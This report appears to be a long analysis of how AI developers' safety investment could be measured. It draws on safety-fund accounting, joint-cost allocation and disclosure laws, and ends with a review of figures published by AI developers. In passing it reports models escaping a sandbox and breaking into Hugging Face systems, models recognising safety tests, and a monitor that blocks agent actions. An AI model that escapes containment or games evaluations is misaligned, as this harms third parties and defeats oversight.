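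The formula depends on the industry. One listed company's internal policy, *安全生产费用财务管理办法* (2023), sets out the rates for its own businesses. An underground metal mine sets aside 15 yuan per tonne of ore, and an open-pit one 5 yuan. A hazardous chemicals business sets aside a share of the previous year's revenue: 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan, 2.25% of the next 90 million, 0.55% of the next 900 million, and 0.2% of anything above that. A business with revenue of 2 billion yuan therefore sets aside 9.4 million, or about 0.5%. Builders set aside a percentage of each project's cost, and a template for company policies, *安全生产投入保障与管理办法*, quotes rates from 1.5% for roads and ports to 3.5% for mines.

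Suppose a company must set aside 100, and spends 40 on safety training and 60 on equipment. Its accountant makes these entries under Chinese accounting standards:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside 100 | Production costs 100 | Special reserve 100 |
| Pay for training | Special reserve 40 | Cash 40 |
| Buy equipment | Equipment 60 | Cash 60 |
| Write the equipment down at once | Special reserve 60 | Accumulated depreciation 60 |

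The special reserve is part of shareholders' equity, and no cash moves when the company creates it. If the company sells all its output that year, profit falls by 100 and the reserve rises by 100, so total equity stays the same until the company spends the money. Once the company has spent it all, the reserve is back at zero, and the company owns equipment that cost 60 but has a recorded value of zero.

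International standards do not treat setting money aside as an expense, because the company has not yet bought anything. A company that follows them can show the 100 as a transfer within equity, from retained profits to the special reserve, and reverse the transfer as it spends. It charges the training immediately and spreads the equipment over its useful life. If that is five years, the two methods produce these expenses:

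| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standards | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| International standards | 52 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Mainland companies listed in Hong Kong may use either set of standards. Those that publish accounts under both include a note reconciling the two. Before tax, the note for this company would add 48, the part of the equipment's cost not yet charged, to its first-year profit and equity, and then subtract 12 from profit in each of the next four years.

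The two methods differ even more if the company spends nothing. Under Chinese standards it still charges 100, so it cannot raise its reported profit by postponing safety work. Readers can also see from the growing reserve that the company has fallen behind on that work, whereas a company that expenses its safety spending in the usual way reports no such reserve.

The formula is crude. It distinguishes underground mines from open pits but doesn't account for how safely each mine is run. For hazardous chemicals it uses the previous year's revenue, so a business that has since tripled in size sets aside money for only a third of its current activity. The reserve also records only that money was spent, so a company could spend it all on ineffective training. *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses* (Ma, Xu and Ma, 2023) recommends that government supervisors,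 outside agencies and the companies themselves help standardise how the funds are managed.

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell steeply as the funds came into use, but in the same period the government closed thousands of small mines and many larger ones mechanised, so national totals cannot show how much the funds contributed. Some proposals would set a minimum safety budget for AI developers. If a similar formula were used for them, its effect would also be hard to separate from other changes.

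### How a public AI evaluation body could report

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its results appear in the department's annual report and accounts (DSIT, 2026). The report states that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff, and has access agreements with the major developers. Its Inspect platform, which is free for anyone to use, has become an international reference point for evaluations.

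These all measure capacity or activity. In the same statement, the department's most senior official gives the cost of several related programmes, including £187 million for digital skills and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI, but not the cost of the institute. The department is responsible for £58.5 billion of research investment over four years, so a reader could not detect a change in the institute's budget from that total.

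The department's headline indicator does not measure the institute's work either. The report places the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the percentage of adults who say they have encountered harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. The institute could find a way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, or lose all its staff, without changing that figure.

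The institute's balance sheet is unlikely to show a platform it gives away as an asset. UK departments follow international accounting standards, adapted for the public sector, which require an organisation to control the benefits of anything it records as an asset. The institute would struggle to show that it does.

A better report could borrow from the US standard and give the institute's full cost for five years, including a share of any public supercomputer it uses without paying. It would also give the number of test suites, how many were added and withdrawn, and their condition, as FASAB did for monuments. The table shows three years of such a report for an invented institute. A suite "works" if staff have confirmed during the year that the newest models do not recognise it and that it still separates strong models from weak ones.

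| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | £40 million | £50 million | £60 million |
| Test suites at start of year | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Added | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Retired | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Test suites at end of year | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Of which work | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Models tested before release | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Serious flaws reported to developers | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Of which developers repaired | 10 | 9 | 4 |

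Cost, test suites and models tested all rise every year. But by the third year only half the suites work, so the drop in flaws found from 15 to 9 may mean that the tests have become worse at finding them. Developers also fixed a smaller share of the flaws the institute found. National accounts would record three years of rising output if costs grew faster than prices.

The institute could publish all these figures without revealing any test questions. Because staff would be judging their own work, it would need to explain how they decide that a suite works. The US experience suggests settling from the start who will check those judgements. The National Audit Office audits a department's financial statements, but its review of the performance report mainly covers whether that report is consistent with them. Counts of working test suites would go in the performance report, so they would be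 checked less closely unless the government appointed someone with the technical skill to open and run a sample of the suites.

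## Separating safety work from capability work

A public institute that only tests AI models can report its full cost as safety investment. A developer mainly works on making models more capable, often using the same staff and chips for safety work, so someone must decide which work counts as safety before calculating the developer's total. Work counts as safety investment if it aims to make harm less likely, and as capability work if it results in a more capable model. A single training run can be both.

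### Four possible definitions

A company could classify work by its purpose, by the team that does it, by its effect, or by whether the company would have done it anyway.

Classifying projects by purpose comes closest to the ordinary meaning of safety investment, and a manager can record the purpose before a project starts. But many projects have several purposes, and outsiders can't see which one mattered most. If reporting more safety investment helps the company, managers have a reason to list safety as the main purpose.

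If a company counts safety investment by team, an auditor can check which team did the work by looking at payroll and at who launched each computing job. But the total then depends on the organisation chart. A company that moved its instruction-training group into the alignment department would report more safety investment even though the work had not changed.

*Defining alignment research* argues against sorting research by whether it can make AI models more aligned or more capable. Important research often connects several fields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds. Darwin's studies of barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. An accountant also has to close the books each year, when a project's main effect may still be years away.

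The last definition counts only what the company would not have done without its concern for safety. It excludes work that pays for itself, which could be a large share. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies want aligned systems partly because they are more useful. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done. The total could also fall when the work had not changed. If customers began to insist on misuse filters, the company would have a commercial reason to run them, and the same filters would no longer count as safety investment.

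### Five hard cases

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a quarter. Sixty go to work that only makes its models more capable, and 40 go to five activities that somebody might call safety. The table shows how many units count as safety under each definition. The definition by effect has two columns, because a company could count all work with a safety benefit or only the part with no capability benefit.

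| Activity | Compute used | Main stated purpose is safety | Safety team runs it | Any safety benefit | Safety benefit only | Would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluations that guide training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer misuse filters | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
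| Cyber defence | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Other capability work | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 27 | 40 | 10 | 7 |

The developer's safety share is anywhere from 7% to 40%, and nobody has lied or miscounted.

How a report classifies training a model to follow instructions affects its totals most. A model that does what its user wants is less likely to cause an accident and is also a better product. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. According to *Alignment and capabilities*, researchers first presented this as an alignment strategy, though the post's author has the "loose impression" that it also improved capabilities significantly. A model that follows instructions well is also more useful to someone whose instructions are harmful, so the safety benefit depends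 on what else the developer does.

All the definitions here classify interpretability the same way, but that could change. If engineers later used a map of the model's internals to choose better training data, the four units would turn out to have had a capability benefit. The developer would then have to correct a published figure or leave it wrong.

Managers can use a test of hacking ability to find out whether a model is dangerous. Researchers can also run it on ten versions of a training method and keep whichever scores highest. The test is the same in both cases, so the classification must depend on who uses the scores and for what. In the example, the developer would have run four of the five units anyway to guide training, and added one unit of final checks for safety reasons.

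Misuse filters do not make a model more capable, but a company might release a more powerful model sooner because it has them. It would also run some filters for commercial reasons, such as stopping fraud that costs it money.

Cyber defence here means training a model to find and repair flaws in software. Customers will pay for that, and an attacker could use the same skill to find flaws to exploit. Protecting the developer's own models from theft is a different kind of cyber defence. It adds nothing to what the models can do, but most companies would guard such valuable property even if they did not care about safety.

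### Westover and Sheffield's definition of capability work

In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield proposed a standard definition of "capabilities activities". They want to slow AI progress through laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies use to make models more capable, and such a limit requires an agreed way to count that compute.

The definition of capabilities activities has three aims. First, substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

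Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and leaves room for people outside the company to use its models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other activities, from the capability total. If those boundaries prove too hard to judge, they suggest counting one or both as capability work.

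They think the boundary is too fuzzy for the definition to identify exactly which activities will improve capabilities, so they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up progress. Suppose a law limits the developer in the example to 50 units of capability work. If an official wrongly counts the four units of interpretability toward the limit, the developer has four fewer units for other things. If the official wrongly exempts a method of generating training data, the developer can put its other 50 units into that method, and the limit may barely slow it down. Companies under pressure will look for wrong exemptions and use them as much as they can.

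Larsen and Dean, writing the same month, likewise count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capability work.

This caution is a drawback if the same classification is used to judge how much a company does for safety. A developer would get credit for safety work done in a separate department but not for equally useful work done through its main training runs. If the limit were strict, the developer might cut training that serves both purposes to make room for training that serves only capabilities.

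Readers also can't treat everything outside the capability total as safety investment, because it can include product development. A company could double its non-capability share through app design alone. The definition also treats activities that use little compute as unimportant, which makes sense for a limit on compute but not for a total of money or staff time. Fifty researchers who plan safeguards and interview outside experts may cost millions of dollars a year and use almost no compute.

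### Thomas's argument about joint costs

Even if everyone agreed which work serves both safety and capability, they would still have to divide its cost. A cost that serves two or more purposes is called a joint cost. In two studies, published in 1969 and 1974, the accounting theorist Arthur Thomas argued that any allocation of a joint cost is arbitrary, because no theory justifies one allocation over another, and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact could verify or refute it.

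Callen's *Financial Cost Allocations* (1977) illustrates the argument with two projects. Undertaken alone, Project A costs $1,000 and loses $178 of its value in the first year, while Project B costs $500 and loses $54. A company that undertakes both saves some money and earns extra revenue, and the combined loss of value in the first year is $227, which is $5 less than the sum of the separate losses.

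The accountant could charge A its stand-alone $178 and B the remaining $49, or charge B its stand-alone $54 and A the remaining $173. Each method treats one as an addition to the other, but the company started both at once. Its bank statements, machines and sales would be the same either way, so an auditor could not use them to determine which method was right.

The same problem arises with the developer's 30 shared units of compute for the quarter, which comprise instruction training (18 units), evaluations that guide training (5) and cyber defence (7). A log can show that a chip ran for an hour, which program it ran and who started it, but not how to divide the hour between two purposes that the program served throughout.

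Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how far the amount charged to one item can vary with the choice of method. For the developer's safety work, the range runs from 10 units, if all the shared work counts as capability, to 40, if it all counts as safety. A claim that safety received 50 units would still be false under any division, because only 40 units contributed to safety at all.

Accountants nevertheless continued to allocate joint costs. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy describe the apparent arbitrariness of these allocations as a long-standing, unresolved problem and propose gradual changes to existing practice instead of a radical replacement.

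### The reply from cost-sharing theory

Callen's reply to Thomas uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method adds the purposes one at a time and charges each for the extra cost it causes. Because the order is arbitrary, each purpose's final share is its average charge over every possible order.

The developer would need 10 + 30 = 40 units if it did only the safety work, and 60 + 30 = 90 if it did only the capability work. Doing both takes 100. If safety arrives first, it pays 40 and capability pays the other 60. If capability arrives first, it pays 90 and safety pays only 10. The averages are:

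safety = ½ × 40 + ½ × (100 − 90) = 25

capability = ½ × 90 + ½ × (100 − 40) = 75

The method splits the 30 shared units equally, because each purpose would need all of them on its own. The safety share is therefore 25%. In Callen's example, the method charges about $175 to project A and $52 to project B.

Other simple rules give different answers:

| How the developer divides the 30 shared units | Safety share |
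|---|---|
| All to capability | 10% |
| In proportion to the compute that serves only one purpose (10 to 60) | 14.3% |
| By the Shapley value | 25% |
| So that total charges are in proportion to stand-alone costs (40 to 90) | 30.8% |
| All to safety | 40% |

Callen defends the Shapley value by citing a proof that it is the only method that satisfies three conditions. First, a project that doesn't interact with the rest of the company bears its own cost. Second, two projects that don't interact with each other receive the same total charge whether the accountant considers them together or separately. Third, projects with the same costs and revenues receive the same charge. Callen argues that if accountants accept these conditions, their allocations are no longer arbitrary.

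This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge of incorrigibility. Thomas asked whether anything outside the accounts could show an allocation to be wrong. Callen uses a different test, calling an allocation method corrigible if it is the only one that satisfies reasonable criteria. An auditor could check that 25% follows from the developer's figures and the three conditions, but she could not find anything in the data centre that made 25% true and 30.8% false.

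Which conditions an allocation method should meet is also unsettled. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that only one procedure for setting the unit costs of jointly produced goods has four properties they considered desirable, so anyone who wants different properties may need a different procedure. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, surveyed methods based on the Shapley value and on a rival, the nucleolus, and added one of their own. The nucleolus makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible. With two purposes it gives the same 25% as the Shapley value, but with three or more the two methods can give different answers.

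A weaker requirement is that no purpose should be charged more than it would cost on its own. *A comment on Gerchak and Gupta's 'On apportioning costs to customers'* applies this idea to customers who share an inventory system, and finds a region of "fair" divisions, centred on the Shapley value, that leave no customer worse off for having joined. For the developer, that region runs from 10 to 40 units, so every rule in the table meets the requirement.

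The Shapley value also depends on how the developer lists its purposes, even if it uses its chips in the same way. Suppose it divides capability into coding and science, each of which needs all 30 shared units. Three purposes now share those units instead of two, so safety's part falls from 15 units to 10 and the safety share from 25% to 20%. If the developer instead keeps capability whole and divides safety into preventing accidents and preventing misuse, the two safety purposes together account for 20 shared units, and the safety share rises to 30%.

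A more serious difficulty is estimating what safety work would cost on its own. The figure of 40 units holds only if safety researchers could do their work without the 60 units of capability work. A developer might reply that they need its most advanced model to study, so all 60 units serve safety as well. The stand-alone cost of safety would then be 100 units, and its Shapley share would be ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55 units, or 55% of the total. The developer could then spend more on making its models powerful and report much of the increase as safety investment. A reporting rule would have to specify whether training the model under study counts as a cost of safety work, because the Shapley formula takes stand-alone costs as given.

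Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that Shapley's conditions could serve as accounting conventions for assigning costs and setting internal prices, to give managers of separate departments good incentives. That purpose is easier to defend than a claim to have found the true division of costs, because a company can observe how its managers respond to a charge.

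### Whether test results can separate the two

If researchers could measure safety and capability separately, a developer could classify a project by which score it raised. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks allow this. It compared dozens of chat models to see whether those with greater general capability or more training compute also scored higher on the benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities.

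A developer can improve its score on some safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model. For example, a model that knows more may repeat fewer common misconceptions and do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for the risk that companies present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They want researchers to look instead for differential progress, meaning technical improvements that raise safety out of proportion to a model's other attributes.

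One way to separate the two is to compare a model with others of similar capability. Suppose a developer's score on a safety test rises from 60 to 75 with its new model, and other equally capable models average 72. Then 12 of the 15 points would be expected from greater capability. The remaining three are better evidence of successful safety work, though they could also come from chance or practice on similar questions.

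Safety work may have achieved something even when scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, and some methods improve both. *Alignment and capabilities* cites a 2018 paper in which an OpenAI team proposed debate between AI systems as a way to make them safer, and found that debate also made image classification more accurate. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would have no correlation with capability and would measure nothing.

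The correlations are from 2024 and may not hold for current models. Some of these models could also score higher on safety by recognising the test.

This overlap lends some support to both sides of an old argument. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, says some people accuse AI companies of doing capability work under the name of alignment, while others reply that the two are too closely tied for anyone to do good alignment research without capability gains. TW123 thinks that people in this argument often want to know whether a researcher is a good person for doing the work. People preparing a compute report don't have to answer that question, but they still have to assign the work to a line, and the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied are a poor guide to which line it belongs on.

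### What a fixed convention makes comparable

Ordinary company accounts contain many allocations that nobody can prove correct. Oxera's *Allocation of indirect costs* notes that, under the international standard on inventories, companies should allocate indirect costs on a "rational and consistent basis". A factory can divide its rent between products by floor area or by machine hours, but it shouldn't switch whenever the other method gives a more flattering result.

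A safety report could follow the same principle. If a developer always counts shared work as capability, a rise in its safety share from 10% to 12% means a larger part of its compute went to work that serves only safety. The developer can't produce that rise by changing how it divides shared work. Readers can also compare developers that use the same rule and recognise the same work as shared.

But the rule can determine whether the share appears to rise or fall. Suppose the developer adds two units of pure safety work and eight of pure capability work in the next quarter, and cuts shared work by ten.

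| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serves only safety | 10 | 12 |
| Serves both | 30 | 20 |
| Serves only capability | 60 | 68 |
| Safety share if shared work counts as capability | 10% | 12% |
| Safety share by the Shapley value | 25% | 22% |
| Safety share if shared work counts as safety | 40% | 32% |

A developer that counts shared work as capability work would report progress, while one that used either of the other rules would report a decline, even if each had applied its rule consistently for years. Which trend matters more depends on how much the lost shared work contributed to safety, and no method of dividing its cost can measure that.

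The developer could publish the three amounts of compute as well as the share. Readers could then apply whichever rule suited their purpose, and see how much of any change came from the shared work. They would still depend on the developer, or an auditor, to decide which projects belong in the shared category. A company that wanted a better figure would have the most room to get one through this classification, for example by describing a project with a small capability benefit as having none.

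A developer's rule for what counts as safety work also needs revising as the work changes. A type of training that began as safety research may become a routine part of every product, and a rule that still counts it as safety would overstate the total. If the developer recalculates a few earlier quarters under the new rule, readers can tell how much of the difference comes from the new definition.

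## What AI developers must disclose and what they have disclosed

No law or code requires AI developers to report how much money, compute or staff time they devote to safety, so none defines which work counts as safety. The rules mostly cover procedures. A few developers have voluntarily published figures, and Anthropic's are the most detailed.

### What the rules ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. Before releasing a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took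 part. Companies don't have to disclose what this work costs or how many people do it, so one with five evaluators could publish much the same framework as one with 200.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer said in its framework that safety would receive at least 10% of its research compute, it would have to meet that commitment or amend the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing compute figures in these frameworks first, but they want developers to move soon to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial disclosures.

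New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to be closer to the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither law requires developers to report what they spend on safety.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to give the people who manage the most serious risks enough staff, money, information and compute. But what counts as enough depends on the risk, and the code neither sets a minimum nor requires companies to publish a total. On a separate form in the code, signatories record how much compute and energy went into training a model, so the EU's AI Office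 can learn the size of a training run but not how much compute went to safety. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, such a company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it chose for measuring progress, and facts about how the company did by those standards. If the board chose safety share as a standard, it would have to report the facts about it, but it could instead choose the number of safety papers or of models tested. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires it to.

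Only the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process explicitly covers investment. The process is a set of voluntary commitments that began with the G7 countries. In one of the framework's seven sections, organisations describe in their own words how they advance research and investment in safety, security and related subjects, and the OECD publishes their answers. A developer can therefore complete the section by describing its research teams and grants without disclosing its total investment.

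### Anthropic's measurement of one week

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published three kinds of internal measurement: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July. As Soni reported for Reuters, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Of the compute used for research carried out by AI, about 12% went to safety work.

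*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave two reasons for measuring compute: how a developer allocates it shows where the developer is concentrating its efforts, and it is among the easiest inputs to AI research for an outsider to verify.

Anthropic produced the figures with a classifier that sorted the week's computing into categories. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called its estimates conservative. This is one way to handle the problem of joint costs. Larsen and Dean's rule is stricter and would count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capability work.

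The two rules could give very different safety shares. The invented developer in the previous section used 10 units of compute for pure safety work, 30 for work that served both purposes and 60 for pure capability work. Suppose that 12 of the 30 shared units mainly served safety, 8 served both purposes equally and 10 mainly served capability. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts the last two groups as capability work, the safety share is 22%. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, which counts only pure safety work as safety, it is 10%. Anthropic's rule is conservative about ties, but its figure could still include work that makes models more capable.

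According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the post, an outsider could check the figures only if Anthropic published its category definitions with the results and someone reran the classifier on a random sample of the work. Rerunning the classifier would show whether Anthropic had reported the results accurately, but someone would have to read the sampled projects to find out whether the classifier was systematically wrong, for example by treating every project that mentions evaluations as safety work. Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, so that they can monitor figures like these.

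Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety could therefore account for 6% of compute but a much larger share of staff or salaries.

The share also depends on the total, so starting or pausing a large training run would change it even if safety work stayed the same. One week in July is too short to show how much the share varies, though Soni says Anthropic will publish its measures regularly. The company expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

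The 6% and 12% are also shares of a total that excludes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, capability research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%, so other research is about 6% of research compute. Classifiers that check for misuse take another 4% of all compute. If safety consisted of the other research and the classifiers, it would take 8% of all compute, and the research figure would leave out half of it. Anthropic's prospectus, which appeared a month after the measurement, gives no safety total.

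The oversight figures in the same post measure how much checking Anthropic does. Its monitoring system screens every action by its research and engineering agents before they carry it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system reviewed records of the agents' work afterwards, and staff looked at about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures are unusually specific, but a block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through. Park suggests measuring the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor catches and having independent testers try to get past it.

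### How the 12% became something else

Some press accounts changed the meaning of the second figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) states that AI-driven research made up about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. Soni, BusinessToday and Park all report the 12% as safety's share of AI-driven research, and don't state how large that research was.

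The two correct figures do put a limit on its size. Suppose all research used 100 units of compute, so that safety used 6, and AI-driven research used x of the 100. Safety work within the AI-driven part was then 0.12x, which can't be more than the 6 units for all safety work:

0.12x ≤ 6, so x ≤ 50

AI-driven research could have used up to about half of the research compute. If it used 25 of every 100 units, safety would have received 3 of those 25 and 3 of the other 75 (4%). If it used only 12, the figure EconoTimes gives, safety would have received about 1.4 of those 12 and 5.2% of the other 88.

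A third number in the post adds to the confusion. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, where "led" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. This figure is based on how much of the work Claude could do, not on compute, so it doesn't contradict either version of the 12%.

Ghaffary reported in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This wording replaces research compute with all computing, and safety work with monitoring alone. A reader who saw only this version might compare it with OpenAI's monitoring figure of 20% and conclude that OpenAI was doing two or three times as much.

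### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

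That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The original commitment was a share of a fixed amount of compute for one research programme. Under the later wording, the total could grow with the company, and the share could include safety work that OpenAI was already doing for its products.

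Even the first version could be read in several ways. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and the yearly amount doubles each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. The table shows how many units would go to safety under each reading.

| What the company promises | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
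| A fifth of the first year's compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of each year's own compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

Safety would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. OpenAI published no running account of how much compute it had allocated, so outsiders couldn't check the pledge under any reading. Kahn's report is good evidence that the team got less than it was promised, but it relies on unnamed sources and gives no measured share to compare with Anthropic's 6%.

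### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's other 20% figure, which is unrelated to the pledge, comes from a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced the monitoring system. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

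A reader would need to know how much work the system covers to turn the overhead into a share of all compute. If OpenAI used 100 units before and the system covers 30 of them, monitoring adds 6 units, which is 5.7% of the new total (6 ÷ 106). If the system covers 5 units, monitoring takes 1% of the total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the share would be 16.7% (20 ÷ 120).

Like other spending figures, the overhead doesn't measure how much safety the money bought, and it would fall if engineers made the monitor more efficient. It also excludes the cost of the two-week pause and the delayed training run.

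### Counting people

Staff measures can capture research that compute measures miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident.

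This is an increase in effort, but OpenAI gave no starting level. The total might have gone from 100 workweeks to 177 or from 1,000 to 1,770. The safety share of research time rose only if total research time grew by less than 77%. The figure also depends on researchers recording their time consistently. If more of them began to log work as safety after the incident, when managers were paying attention to it, part of the increase would come from relabeling.

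Outsiders have tried to estimate how much AI developers invest in safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests, in what she calls a rough estimate, that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She concludes that investment in safety roles looks negligible beside the money spent on making models more powerful. Outside estimates of headcount usually have to rely on job titles and public profiles, which don't show how staff divide their time.

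Comparing the number of safety staff with the amount spent on capability work is also a problem, because that spending includes chips. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research salaries and $9 billion on research compute. If safety researchers are 10% of its staff and use 2% of its compute, safety receives $100 million in pay and $180 million in compute, or 2.8% of the total. A headcount would show 10%.

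Headcounts are also becoming a worse guide to how much research gets done. OpenAI estimates that coding agents now complete almost half of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Two safety teams with the same headcount could therefore get very different amounts of help from agents.

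### Counting publications

Anyone can count a laboratory's publications without its cooperation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this in January 2026 with 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model, Gemini-Flash-3, used each title to estimate the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its share of safety publications had changed over time.

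Safety's share of published research fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. The results surprised the analyst, who had expected Anthropic to stand out as the most safety-focused company. Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while its product teams began to publish more, which would lower the safety share.

The samples also cover different periods. OpenAI's posts go back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Posts on a company's front page are partly advertising, whereas a paper index lists much of the routine research, so the analyst thinks DeepMind's share is a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than the other two shares are. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one title would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

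Each publication counts once, whether it reports a weekend's experiment or two years of work by a large team. Rounding adds to the distortion, since a title with a 51% chance of being about safety counts in full and one with 49% doesn't count at all. The count also omits work that companies don't publish. DeepMind safety researchers told the analyst that they had more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. Security work may also go unpublished because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker.

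### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

No other leading developer appears to have published the share of its compute, spending or staff time that goes to safety. The nearest figure from Google DeepMind is the growth rate of its AGI safety and alignment team, which studies severe risks from highly capable AI. In August 2024, members of the team wrote that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. Like OpenAI's 77%, these figures show the direction of change but not the share of resources that goes to safety. Meta and xAI have published frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and how they respond, but not the resources they devote to this work. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include setting up safety teams but specify no minimum size.

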